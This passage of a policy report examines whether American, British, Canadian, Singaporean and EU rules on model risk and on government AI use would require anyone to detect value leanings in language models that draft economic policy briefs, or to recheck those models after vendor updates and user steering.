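In a footnote, the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI models from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving." The guidance's principles still apply to other AI models, so an older text classifier that scores statements as hawkish or dovish, but cannot write, may still count as a model. If a bank replaces it with a language model that does the same job, the guidance no longer applies, even though the new model is harder to check.

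Even without the exclusion, the rules wouldn't cover the energy memo, because it contains no quantitative estimate by the model itself. The definition of model risk is another obstacle. A bank that relies on a bad model of loan defaults loses money, but a ministry that recommends an energy policy because of an unnoticed leaning may suffer no financial harm, since the cost falls on one group of households or another.

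An institution could still follow the guidance voluntarily to check a language model, and some of it would help with the bias test. Validators are supposed to assess and document a model's assumptions, "qualitative judgments" and choice of data. They should also consider aggregate risk, which arises when several models share assumptions, data or methods. The same risk arises when ten government offices use one language model, although the agencies had banks' portfolios in mind.

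The agencies' advice for validators who cannot evaluate a model's theory would help less. The agencies suggest measures of interpretability or a comparison with other models. Comparing one language model with another is a poor way to find a leaning, because models' answers differ far less than economists' do.

The section on vendors is the part relevant to the change test. The agencies acknowledge that a bank may not receive a vendor's code, data or methodology. The bank should still understand the model's design and development data, and keep checking that the model is accurate and fit for purpose. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the principles still apply even when a bank cannot validate the product. If a bank customises the product, validators should document, justify and evaluate each adjustment. A standing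 instruction to "consider vulnerable households" would be such an adjustment, and to write down the reason for it, somebody would have to decide whether the bank wanted it.

That procedure covers only changes the customer makes deliberately. A vendor can update the model without the customer knowing, and an economist who argues with the model for an hour can steer it without adjusting anything a validator would document. Sullivan & Cromwell, another law firm, lists "streamlined expectations" for validating vendor models among the main differences from the 2011 guidance. A bank that relies on a closed model might welcome the streamlining, but it makes it less likely that anyone will look for an unannounced change in the model's leanings.

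### What the exclusion leaves in place

Banks still have to manage the risks of generative AI. In *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion piece for the trade newspaper American Banker, Stanley (2026) argued that the technology may be moving too fast for definitive guidance to be practical, but that banks are still obliged to face its risks. The guidance supports the second point. The footnote that excludes generative AI leaves each bank to determine the controls for tools outside the guidance's scope through its own risk management and governance practices. In another footnote, the regulators warn that they may still act against violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, that result from poor management of model risk.

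By June, regulators had begun asking banks about AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters.

Stanley is right that excluded does not mean exempt, but a general duty to control a tool does not require anyone to test its values. A bank could meet the duty with access controls, staff training and a rule that someone must read every draft. The threat of action against unsafe practices does little to help either, because it concerns the bank's safety. An economics department could circulate briefs that consistently favour borrowers over savers without putting the bank's solvency at risk.

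The agencies may eventually fill the gap. The OCC's April bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), promised that they would issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk, particularly banks' use of generative and agentic AI. On 9 July, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consultancy CRA, still described the request as planned, and it had apparently not appeared by early December. The request would only begin a consultation, and the agencies would write any new guidance after that.

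### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC acted first and on its own, publishing Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners, the officials who inspect banks. The title refers to ordinary AI and does not imply that a system is more capable than people. An executive order signed this autumn introduced "Super Intelligence" as the government's term for the technologies it previously called artificial intelligence, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities".

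This framework's scope includes language models. The OCC notes that the April guidance still applies to AI that is neither generative nor agentic, so the new framework is mainly relevant to generative and agentic systems. Its sixteen components include permitted use, risk classification, human oversight, model risk management, testing and vendor risk.

The OCC's framework for examiners cannot pass the bias or change tests, because both concern what a framework requires and this one requires nothing of banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks even to use the document to assess themselves. Examiners can use it to decide what to ask, and their questions will probably influence banks, so its content still matters.

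None of the sixteen components has bias or value judgements in its title. The closest is data governance, which may address whether data are representative. Checking that would be useful for a model that simulates households, but less useful for one that drafts policy advice, because its leaning may not come from unrepresentative data.

The framework is more promising on how to handle systems that change. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the framework's component on model risk. Some established principles "may be instructive" for developing, validating and monitoring these systems, but a bank can adapt the frequency, scope and independence of that work. Reasons to adapt it include how fast a system changes, whether it gives different answers to the same input, and whether the bank depends on a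 vendor that continuously updates it. These features also make it hard to measure a leaning once and for all. The summary also describes a bank reassessing a use after any material change, and testing in proportion to how much the use matters.

Examiners would probably never test a drafting tool closely. The OCC says a bank should classify risk by consequences instead of technical sophistication, so a simple rule-following agent that can initiate payments could be riskier than "a sophisticated model limited to internal drafting assistance". This is sensible for a bank, since a drafting tool cannot send money to the wrong account. In a finance ministry, however, the minister may see the evidence only through the draft. The energy memo is internal drafting assistance, and it concerns a choice between policies worth 900 million and 1,000 million euros.

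An institution that borrowed the framework could correct for this. The risk classification depends partly on the consequences of the decision, so a ministry could classify a memo that ranks policies as high risk and a grammar tool as low risk. It would have to make that distinction itself for each use, because both count as drafting.

Higher-risk uses may need more human oversight, which the framework divides into two kinds. A human "in the loop" reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it, while a human "on the loop" monitors the system and can intervene. Neither is well suited to finding a leaning. A manager who approves the energy memo sees the wording but not the studies the model left out, and someone watching for unusual behaviour will see nothing unusual in a well-written draft. The OCC's own document is an example of the first kind, since the agency prepared it with the help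 of AI and says that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content.

State regulators have taken a similar approach. American Banker's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that in September their umbrella group published questions, lists of documents and risk tiers for examiners to use.

### The proposal on vendors

Most institutions buy their language models, so rules about suppliers could cover some of what rules about models miss. On 11 September 2026, the three agencies and the National Credit Union Administration proposed new guidance on third-party risk, the risk a bank takes on by relying on an outside company. It would replace 2023 guidance that the agencies now consider "overly detailed", according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

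The proposal describes good practice at each stage of a supplier relationship and leaves banks to adapt it to their size and risks. Banks would remain liable for what suppliers do when carrying out regulated banking activities. The proposal could help with the change test, because a bank negotiating a contract for a language model can ask for notice of updates, continued access to the old version and time to test the new one. An institution badly needs these terms if it would otherwise learn of changes only from its own tests.

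But the proposal doesn't bring the agencies much closer to the bias test. They want to focus on material financial risks and breaches of law, and a slightly higher weight on poor households is normally neither. Liability for regulated activities would not help, since summarising research on energy relief is not a regulated activity. The guidance would also be non-binding and is not yet final. Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) reports that the deadline for comments moved from 16 November to 16 December.

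### No event shows that a weight was wrong

Even if the agencies lifted the exclusion and made all of the April guidance compulsory, validators would still struggle with normative leanings. The guidance relies on outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with events, to show whether the model works, but events can't show which value judgement is right. The agencies expect this comparison to help even when a model's design relies heavily on expert judgement, saying that it "helps to evaluate the quality of that judgment".

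That advice works in banking because a bank's goal is largely settled. Suppose a lender earns $5 on each loan that a borrower repays and loses $45 on each default. It breaks even when 10% of borrowers default, so it should lend only to applicants whose chance of default is below 10%. If a manager set the limit at 20%, loans with a 15% chance of default would lose $2.50 each on average, and the losses would eventually appear in the accounts. The lender can therefore detect a bad judgement about the limit, as well as a bad forecast, from its results, because the gains and losses are both in dollars and both belong to the lender.

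In the energy case, the payment leaves poorer households 150 million euros better off than the tax cut would, and richer households 250 million worse off. One language model writes as if ε were 0.2, and at that value the payment is 45 million worse than the tax cut after weighting. Another writes as if ε were 1.2, and at that value the payment is 236 million better. The ministry adopts the payment, and a year later every household has gained or lost exactly what the costings predicted. Outcomes analysis reveals no error in either model's figures, even though the models made opposite recommendations.

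To decide whether the policy succeeded overall, a validator must first choose a value for ε to weigh the gains of the poor against the losses of the rich. A validator who chooses 0.2 will conclude from the results that the second model was wrong, and one who chooses 1.2 will conclude that the first was, so the results alone can't show which model was right.

Surveys of wellbeing before and after the payment could correct the factual part of ε, the belief about how much more an extra euro improves a poor person's wellbeing than a richer person's. They could not show how much more a government should care about the people who are worst off. An election defeat would not settle that either, since voters can dislike a fair policy or the government behind it.

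Outcomes analysis can also catch a leaning that distorts factual estimates, as happened in the experiment on charitable bets. If a model similarly underestimated the cost of policies that help poor households, a validator could find the pattern by grouping its forecast errors by who benefits from each policy.

The pattern might take a long time to appear. Suppose a model understates the cost of such policies by 2% on average, and its individual forecasts miss by about 10% in either direction for other reasons. The average error over n forecasts then has a standard error of 10/√n per cent, so the 2% bias reaches twice the standard error only after 100 forecasts. A ministry that estimates the cost of 20 such policies a year would need five years, and by then its vendor would have replaced the model several times.

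### Treating a value as an assumption

Defenders of the existing approach can reasonably reply that outcomes analysis is only one part of validation, and that banks already use models whose results they cannot compare with events, such as those that estimate losses in a crisis that has not happened. Under the 2011 letter, validators who lack the data for a key test should pay more attention to the model's limitations and inform senior managers, who can adjust the output, restrict the model's use or rely on other methods. Banks could treat a value leaning as another such limitation.

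The April guidance also gives validators a way to examine it, because testing can include comparing alternative assumptions. In this kind of test, called sensitivity analysis, the analyst changes one assumption, reruns the model and sees whether the conclusion holds. In principle, the assumption can be a value judgment as well as a factual claim. A validator could ask to see the energy policies compared at several values of ε and check that the recommendation changes at 0.37.

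A validator can change ε in a spreadsheet without changing anything else, but a language model has no cell containing ε, so the validator has to change the prompt, which may change other things too. When researchers told Gemma to be more averse to risk, it began to choose the worse of two equally risky projects. A recommendation that changes when the prompt mentions equality might therefore reflect a different ε, worse arithmetic or both. To isolate the value judgement, the ministry could calculate the weighted totals in its own software and use the language model only to describe them, but that restricts the model's role more than it validates the model.

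Effective challenge could also extend to values, but the challengers would need a task other than judging the values themselves. The agencies want challengers who are objective and expert. An expert can be right about whether mortgage defaults depend on house prices, but a validator with a doctorate in statistics has no more authority than the economist who wrote the prompt to decide how much a euro for a poor household should count. Validators who judged that would only replace the model's leaning with their own.

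They could instead establish who chose the value, whether that person had the authority to choose it, and whether the drafts are consistent with it. These are factual questions that independent reviewers are well placed to answer. Independence matters more than usual here because a validator who starts from a neutral request is more likely to notice where the model's output merely reflected the economist's views.

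The third ingredient of effective challenge, influence, is harder to provide. Validators who find a fault in a bank's own model can have the developers rebuild it, but they cannot make a vendor retrain a closed commercial model in which they find a leaning. They can still change the model's instructions, stop staff from using it for some tasks or reject it.

Validation also needs a standard for passing. Banks set thresholds in advance for how far a forecast may miss, and a model that exceeds them needs correction. An equivalent threshold for a leaning requires a target value and a tolerance around it, and the American guidance supplies neither. A British validator could start from the Green Book's ε of 1.3, but an American validator has had no suggested figure since OMB withdrew its 1.4.

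## Do British, Canadian, Singaporean and EU rules cover them?

American bank regulators left generative AI out of their guidance on model risk. Their counterparts in Britain, Canada and Singapore included it, and the European Union has a general AI law that applies to language models. These rules could be useful for policy work if they cover how ministries and central banks use language models, require someone to look for leanings in the answers, and require new checks as users change their prompts and vendors update the models.

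The British rules are the oldest. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, published *Model risk management principles for banks*, usually called SS1/23, in 2023. Since May 2024 the principles have applied to British banks, building societies and some investment firms that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. In April 2026, the regulator's *LIAF01/26* amended SS1/23 only to clarify that firms don't have to follow the principles to get those capital models approved.

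Canada's equivalent is *Guideline E-23*, from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI). It takes effect on 1 May 2027 and will apply to all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which is both a central bank and a regulator, issued its final guidelines on AI risk management on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all AI technologies, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). The expectations on oversight start on 7 October 2027 and those on controls over an AI system's life cycle start a year later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

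The British, Canadian and Singaporean documents set out what supervisors expect of financial firms, so a finance ministry would follow them only by choice. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, is a law enforced with fines, and it applies to public authorities as well as companies.

### Which uses the rules reach

SS1/23 defines a model as a quantitative method that uses "theories, techniques, and assumptions" from fields such as statistics and economics to turn input data into output. The output can be "quantitative or qualitative", whereas the American definition of 2011 required quantitative estimates. The broader definition covers the language model used for the energy memo, because the model calculates the probability of each next word and produces a qualitative comparison of two policies.

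The Prudential Regulation Authority's (PRA) *SS1/23* (2023) appears to cover language models that banks use as drafting tools. Its summary page says the principles apply "regardless of technology", and the formal definition of a model is broader than a background passage in which the PRA describes models' outputs as "estimates, forecasts, predictions, or projections". A bank could cite that passage to exclude its drafting tools, since a memo that recommends a policy is arguably none of these, but banks seem to accept that the principles apply. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that industry experts at a June meeting noted that firms often classify generative AI systems as high risk under SS1/23.

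OSFI's definition is wider still, covering any use of assumptions or statistical techniques, including AI, that "processes input data to generate results". The law firm Deeth Williams Wall points out that the previous version covered only quantitative estimates. Canada therefore removed a limit that the American regulators kept.

However, a Canadian institution can exempt a model from most checks if it rates the model's risk as negligible. OSFI defines model risk as the risk of "adverse financial impact", which includes damage to reputation, so a bank could reasonably give a low rating to a tool that summarises research on energy relief. A ministry that borrowed the guideline would have to rate its tools by how much they could change a policy.

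MAS covers every kind of AI, including generative AI, which avoids arguments over what counts as a model. Under the draft guidelines, firms that did not use AI as an integrated part of their business needed only basic policies, according to Mondaq's *Navigating AI risk management in financial institutions in Singapore*. If the final version works the same way, an economist's occasional chat with a language model about two costings might get very little scrutiny.

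The EU's AI Act covers language models as "general-purpose AI models", but most of its duties on testing, data and human oversight apply only to high-risk systems. These include AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems for listed uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy.

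The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not include macroeconomic analysis. The nearest entry covers systems that public authorities use to decide whether a person is eligible for essential benefits. An AI system that decided which households received an energy payment would therefore be high-risk, but a language model whose advice led a ministry to create the payment would not, even though that advice affects every household. The entry on democracy doesn't cover advice to a minister either, since it applies to systems intended to influence an election, a referendum or how people vote.

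The European Commission can add uses to the list, but only within the eight areas and only if they threaten health, safety or fundamental rights. The duties on high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, which would make no difference to a model outside the list.

### Bias against people and leanings over outcomes

When financial regulators write about bias, they usually mean discrimination against protected groups of customers. A bank could test every lending decision for such discrimination and still not know how its model weighs equality against total gain.

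A footnote to SS1/23 comes closest to describing a normative leaning. "Designer or data bias" arises when a model's design or data cause some elements to be "more heavily weighted and/or represented than others", with results that "could have ethical and/or social implications". The PRA doesn't limit this to protected groups, or even to customers. The definition fits well if a model's drafts favour equality because supporters of targeted payments wrote more of its training text than opponents did.

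This reading of the footnote is persuasive, but the footnote requires very little of banks. They "may also consider" designer or data bias, where necessary, as one of several factors when they rate a model's complexity. The rating helps determine how closely validators examine the model. A bank could note the potential for bias, give the model a higher rating and then test its accuracy more often, without testing for the bias.

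A firmer rule is that banks should ensure there is "no inappropriate bias in the data used to develop the ...". But customers can rarely inspect a commercial language model's training data, and a leaning may instead come from human feedback or the developer's instructions. The PRA also expects independent reviewers to evaluate the qualitative judgements behind a model and confirm how its key assumptions affect the output. A validator could cite these passages to justify testing for a leaning, but could also easily justify not testing for one.

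The Prudential Regulation Authority's later statements on AI have not closed this gap. In October 2025 it presented its thinking to risk officers from some of the largest firms. The slides for its *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025) cover risk appetite, explainability, data, testing and monitoring, but not bias over outcomes. They warn that popular explanation methods that rank a model's inputs by importance can mislead when the inputs are correlated. A validator should therefore be wary of using such rankings to identify a model's normative leanings.

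Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told a parliamentary committee in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that the Bank intended to build on SS1/23 in 2026. Apparently, no addition on value leanings had appeared by early December.

OSFI's guideline is a better basis for a test because it covers what a model does as well as its data. Under it, an AI model's owner should consider the potential for "biased outcomes, negative social and ethical implications, or privacy risks" before deploying the model. A brief that puts equality ahead of total gain, or the reverse, has social implications whether or not anyone would call it biased. OSFI also suggests including ethics professionals, where appropriate, in the team that manages model risk. They may be more likely than statisticians to ask whose values a draft reflects.

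Still, OSFI's guideline gives an institution good reason to ask about a model's leanings but doesn't oblige anyone to test for them, because an owner can consider a potential problem without measuring it. The more detailed passages are mostly about customers. Data should reflect the model's "intended target population", and unwanted bias can lead to "unfair model outputs". Reviewers may also examine whether outcomes are reasonable, but serious economists have defended values of ε from 0 to well above 1, so a reviewer could call almost any recommendation on energy relief reasonable.

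Singapore's draft guidelines would require firms to apply controls for fairness, among other things, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. In its 2018 principles for financial firms, MAS explained fairness to mean that AI-driven decisions should not systematically disadvantage "individuals or groups of individuals" unless the firm can justify it. If the new guidelines use the word in the same sense, the groups could include richer households, and a model that always recommended the targeted payment would systematically disadvantage them.

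This reading fails for an actual policy choice. Richer households do better under the tax cut and poorer households do better under the payment, so either recommendation disadvantages one of the groups. Deciding which disadvantage is justified requires the same value judgement that the fairness test should examine. MAS wrote the 2018 principles for decisions about customers, where a firm can often justify different treatment by pointing to a difference in risk.

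EU law has the narrowest wording. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their data for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination. This duty wouldn't apply to a model used for macroeconomic analysis. Even where it does apply, distributional weights are unlikely to count as illegal discrimination. They treat people differently according to how well off they are, but so do progressive taxes and means-tested benefits, which are lawful even though the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination on the ground of property.

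### Vendors, updates and prompts

Financial firms buy much of their AI from outside companies. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) takes its figure from a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. A framework that worked only for models built in-house would therefore miss about half of the systems that matter most.

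Under SS1/23, banks should satisfy themselves that vendors' models have been "validated to the same standards" as their own. That is hard with a closed language model, and members of the Bank of England's consortium reported limited transparency from suppliers. Banks should also validate their own use of a vendor's product and monitor the results. This is more practical because banks can test a language model on their own tasks without seeing its weights.

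Banks should repeat their tests after any material change, including changes that build up over time in "dynamic models", which can "adapt, recalibrate, or otherwise change autonomously in response to new inputs". A vendor's update can also be a material change, although it isn't autonomous, because the vendor's staff decide on it. After a material change, banks should compare the model's outputs from before and after it with actual outcomes.

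Comparing two versions of a model is useful even though outcomes cannot show which of two value judgements was right. Suppose a validator gives both versions the same 40 policy choices, and the old version recommends the more equal option 31 times and the new one 18 times. Chance is unlikely to explain so large a difference, and the validator can report it without deciding which version has the better values.

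The PRA is stricter about timing in its slides. It says that checking a dynamic AI model every six months may not be enough, and that banks should consider measurable triggers for a new validation, approved fallback models and, in extreme cases, "kill switches". It also recommends tracking small changes that add up. These measures would help when a vendor updates a model often, provided that the triggers include a measure of the leaning. A trigger based only on accuracy would miss a model that had become more averse to inequality but no less accurate.

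OSFI deals with updates more directly. It says institutions should monitor changes in "external dependencies (for example, version updates)" and record the version and approved uses of each model with non-negligible risk. They should also review a model after changes to its "algorithms, parameters, or supporting operational components". A new standing instruction in the system prompt could reasonably count as a change to a supporting operational component.

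Google's Gemini changed from favouring equal pay to favouring revenue between two versions. A bank following these rules would have had to record the new version and consider a review, but it would have discovered the change only if the review tested how the model weighs competing goals.

Financial firms in Singapore will be accountable for AI in the services they deliver, even if a third party developed or runs it, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). The draft guidelines also called for controls on evaluation, monitoring and change management. These controls would cover a vendor's update, though a firm could limit its evaluation to errors and security. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* that the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) intends to ask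 the industry in 2027 what further guidance it needs on AI agents.

Steering by users is harder to control. Under SS1/23, banks should compare a model's intended use with its actual use. This comparison could show that staff had started to rank policies with a tool approved for summaries, but it would not show that each economist's drafts lean towards that economist's own opinion.

In the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), several participants argued that studying a model's inner workings was no longer tenable or fully effective for complex AI, and some wanted more testing and monitoring of the outputs of whole systems. Members of the consortium also wanted to extend risk management to prompts and to the component that retrieves documents. Checking the whole system would suit validation for normative leanings, because a different prompt or selection of studies can shift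 a recommendation even when the model stays the same. None of these industry proposals is Bank policy.

### What EU law makes developers disclose

The EU's duties on developers of general-purpose models apply regardless of how customers use the models, so they could help a ministry indirectly. They have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers must document the training process, their main design choices and "what the model is designed to optimise for". They must also describe where the data came from and, where applicable, their methods for detecting identifiable biases.

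A validator would learn a great deal from a full account of how a developer trained a model to prefer some answers over others, but developers owe this documentation only to regulators who request it. Customers who build the model into their own systems get a shorter version, which includes the type and origin of the training data. Everyone else has to rely on a public summary of the training content. Under the Commission's template, large developers list the top tenth of web domains by the amount of text they collected from each. This list might show that American newspapers and think tanks supplied much of the text on tax policy, but it couldn't show what the human raters rewarded or what ε the model's advice implies.

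A central bank that fine-tunes an open model on its own speeches will rarely have to document the result. The European Commission's guidelines generally treat an institution as the developer of a modified model only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The bank would probably not have to document any leaning the speeches add.

Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, such as serious harm to public security or to society as a whole. A voluntary code of practice counts harmful manipulation among these risks, including manipulation of high-stakes decision-makers. Finance ministers fit that description, and a leaning in a model that many ministries use could influence several of them at once. This is the most promising argument that EU law covers such leanings, but it is not convincing. The code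 addresses "strategic distortion" of what people believe or do, and a leaning that training left by accident is not strategic, though a bias planted on purpose would fit the wording much better.

The table applies the three tests to each framework:

| Framework | Status in December 2026 | Who has to follow it | Covers language models in policy analysis? | Requires a search for leanings? | Suits steerable and vendor-changed models? |
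|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS1/23 (Britain) | In effect since May 2024 | Banks and some other firms that use their own capital models | Yes | No, though its definition of bias fits | Partly: covers vendors and material changes, but not steering by users |
| Guideline E-23 (Canada) | Final, takes effect on 1 May 2027 | Federally regulated financial institutions | Yes, unless the risk is negligible | No, but owners should consider social and ethical effects | Mostly: names version updates, but not steering by users |
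| MAS guidelines (Singapore) | Final, take effect in October 2027 and October 2028 | All financial institutions | Yes | Probably not: fairness seems to concern customers | Partly: firms are accountable for third-party AI |
| AI Act (EU) | Law, with duties on general-purpose models in effect | Developers and users of AI, including public bodies | Yes, but not as a high-risk use | No | No: developers document their models, but users need not validate them |

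## What governs a central bank's own use of language models?

The Bank of England and the Federal Reserve wrote their rules on model risk for the firms they supervise, not for themselves. Under the Bank of England's rules, SS1/23, a large British bank that buys a language model to draft credit reports should validate it. Those rules would not apply to economists at the Bank of England who used the same model to brief the committee that sets interest rates.

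There is a reasonable case for this gap, because an outside supervisor who checked how a central bank weighs jobs against inflation would gain influence over monetary policy. But a model-written brief could tilt a rate decision through its implied λ, the weight on unemployment, without any bank supervisor examining it, so safeguards have to come from somewhere else.

### Federal rules that reach the Federal Reserve

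The main American instruction on how federal agencies use AI is OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum known as M-25-21. It covers independent regulatory agencies, and the statute that defines them lists the Federal Reserve Board by name. The Board accepts that it is covered. In the Federal Reserve Board's *Super Intelligence (SI) Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum*, it writes that M-25-21 "directs the Board" to submit a plan every two years. (The Board replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" on its pages in October 2026, after the president's order on the term.)

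M-25-21 applies to all AI, including chatbots that draft and summarise, but agencies must apply its minimum safeguards only to "high-impact" AI. Akin's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI*, a law firm's summary, quotes the definition, which requires the output to be a "principal basis for decisions or actions" with a significant effect on rights or safety. A rate decision's effect on millions of people's mortgage payments is hard to describe as an effect on their rights or safety. A staff brief is only one of many things a rate-setter reads, so it may not be a principal basis for the decision. The memorandum also exempts basic and applied research, unless the purpose is to develop AI for the agency's use, and much of what central bank economists do is research.

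In its *AI Use Case Inventory 2025*, the Federal Reserve Board estimates that 1,001 to 5,000 people use chatbots to write first drafts of documents and briefings, and it gives the same range for summarising long reports. It lists both as routine uses, each with one line naming the type of product and the number of users. This follows OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), which provides for consolidated reporting of widely used commercial AI.

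By contrast, a tool that turns manufacturers' survey comments into a sentiment index has its own entry, which lists its purpose, its data source and the date it came into use. The public can therefore learn more about the index than about the chatbot, which may have drafted the briefing that includes the index. The Board reported no uses that affect rights or safety, so it left the inventory's section on risk management blank.

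The Federal Reserve Board's *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21*, last updated in October 2025, describes the Board's internal controls on AI. Staff submit each use of AI to a central team, which decides whether the Board's policy permits it. Software monitors for unauthorised use and can shut it down. The Board plans to use "supervisor and evaluator agents" to detect inaccurate or invented content, and human experts evaluate uses of AI before staff adopt them. These are sensible checks for errors and leaks. The Board conducts a formal impact assessment only for high-impact uses, to check for harm to civil rights, civil liberties, safety or privacy.

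The policy itself is on the Board's intranet, along with the lists of approved models and the guidance on generative AI. Nothing in the published plan requires staff to declare or test value assumptions, but the internal policy might, and an outsider cannot tell. The policy covers only the Board's own work and the functions the Board delegates to the twelve regional Reserve Banks. The Reserve Banks' presidents sit on the rate-setting committee by law rather than by delegation from the Board, so the policy presumably does not cover an economist who briefs one of them. Each Reserve Bank may therefore have its own rules for the briefs its president reads.

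Another memorandum, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, bears more directly on values because it implements the president's order on ideological neutrality. It applies to any language model an agency buys, whatever the use. An agency may ask the vendor for the results of bias tests, such as pairs of prompts on political topics. It may also ask what instructions the system prompt contains for responding when information is incomplete or "subject to individual interpretation", as most evidence on monetary policy is.

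Both requests are optional, and it is unclear whether the memorandum applies to the Federal Reserve. M-26-04 defines "agency" differently from M-25-21, doesn't expressly include independent regulatory agencies, and never mentions the central bank. It will lapse in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. Even if the Board adopted it voluntarily and asked for everything on the list, tests with political prompts could show whether a model treats two parties alike but not whether it writes as if λ were 0.25 or 1.

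### Advice from fellow central banks

The most relevant guidance is the BIS's *Governance of AI adoption in central banks* (2025), written by risk managers from the central banks of Brazil, Canada, Chile, Colombia, Mexico, Peru and the United States. It is not binding. It proposes ten actions that central banks "may want to undertake", such as setting up a committee on AI, keeping an inventory of tools and reporting incidents.

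The report covers text as well as numerical models. Its examples of AI use include analysing policy, summarising documents, drafting reports and writing official speeches in a consistent style. Staff should treat a model's output as a draft that a human expert must review, and label work that used generative AI. One example of a practice to prohibit is publishing AI-generated documents without proper review because they are urgent, which is tempting in the week before a rate decision.

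The report offers less guidance on values. It recommends bias-detection techniques, fairness audits and asking vendors about "biases that may be present". A central bank could read these recommendations as reasons to test for a normative leaning, but the report describes the harm from biased data as unethical, discriminating or stigmatising results. It also remarks that computer systems often "lack parameters to make value judgments", although language models can behave as if they had such parameters.

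The bigger problem is that the report suggests rating an AI project's risk by the sensitivity of the information the model was trained on, has access to or generates. By that measure, a chatbot that summarises published research on inflation is low-risk, unlike a tool that reads confidential bank data. BIS adds that everyday use of commercial tools is generally less risky than a newly developed AI project. This approach makes sense for data leaks, but a leaning can enter a brief just as easily when the model works with public documents. BIS recommends additional validation "even for lower risk use cases" but doesn't specify what the validators should look for.

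### London and Frankfurt

The British government has stronger rules for its own analysts. The Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025) is a manual on quality assurance, first published in 2015 after a review of the models that departments used. Its first rule is a requirement that "all analysis shall be assured", and the person who assures the work must be independent of the analyst. Analysis includes collecting and interpreting information for decisions, so the energy memo qualifies even though the language model calculated nothing.

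Analysts should also keep an assumptions log that records each assumption, its effect on the result, the reason for it, who made it and who signed it off. This is the closest any of these documents comes to a rule for declaring value parameters. An entry for the energy memo could read "ε = 1.3, from the Green Book", with the name of the official who approved it. The log works less well for a hidden leaning, because analysts can only record assumptions they know about.

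The 2025 edition added guidance on "black box" models, whose workings users cannot see, and counts AI among them. It points analysts to bias audits and suggests they consider an ethics committee and automatic checks for unexpected behaviour. The approver must sign off that the team has dealt with the ethical issues. However, the manual allows analysts to do less checking when their work is only one part of a broad evidence base, and a chatbot's summary will usually look like a small part. It adds that the whole evidence base is still likely to need significant assurance.

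CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025) introduces a newer framework for testing AI across government. Teams using it should keep asking whether a system is fair and unbiased, and what happens when things change.

The AQuA Book applies to government departments and their arm's-length bodies, which it defines as including executive agencies, non-departmental public bodies and non-ministerial departments. The Bank of England is none of these, and the manual does not mention it. The Bank's economists therefore do not have to follow it, as HM Treasury's do, though the Bank could choose to. James Benford, then a senior data official at the Bank, described its approach in a 2024 speech called *TRUSTED AI*. "TRUSTED" is an acronym for a set of requirements, including that AI be reliable, tested and ethical. The speech sets out only principles, and the detailed rules for staff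 are apparently internal.

The European Central Bank, by contrast, is subject to the EU's AI Act, which binds EU institutions directly and which the European Data Protection Supervisor enforces against them. But using a language model to draft a brief for the bank's Governing Council is not a high-risk use, so the Act's duties on testing and human oversight would not apply. As with the Bank of England, any internal rules on value assumptions are not public.

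| Document | Whom it binds | Reaches drafting and summarising? | Value assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 | Federal agencies, including the Federal Reserve Board | Yes, but safeguards are mandatory only for high-impact uses | No requirement to declare or test them |
| M-26-04 | Federal agencies that buy language models; unclear for the Federal Reserve | Yes | Vendors' bias tests are optional information |
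| Federal Reserve Board's AI policy | Board staff, and Reserve Banks for delegated functions | Yes | Not public |
| BIS report | Nobody | Yes | Recommends detecting bias, but not value parameters |
| AQuA Book | British departments and arm's-length bodies, but not the Bank of England | Yes | A log should record each known assumption and who approved it |
| AI Act, as it applies to the European Central Bank | The bank itself | Yes, but not as a high-risk use | No requirement to declare or test them |

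### What a committee would catch

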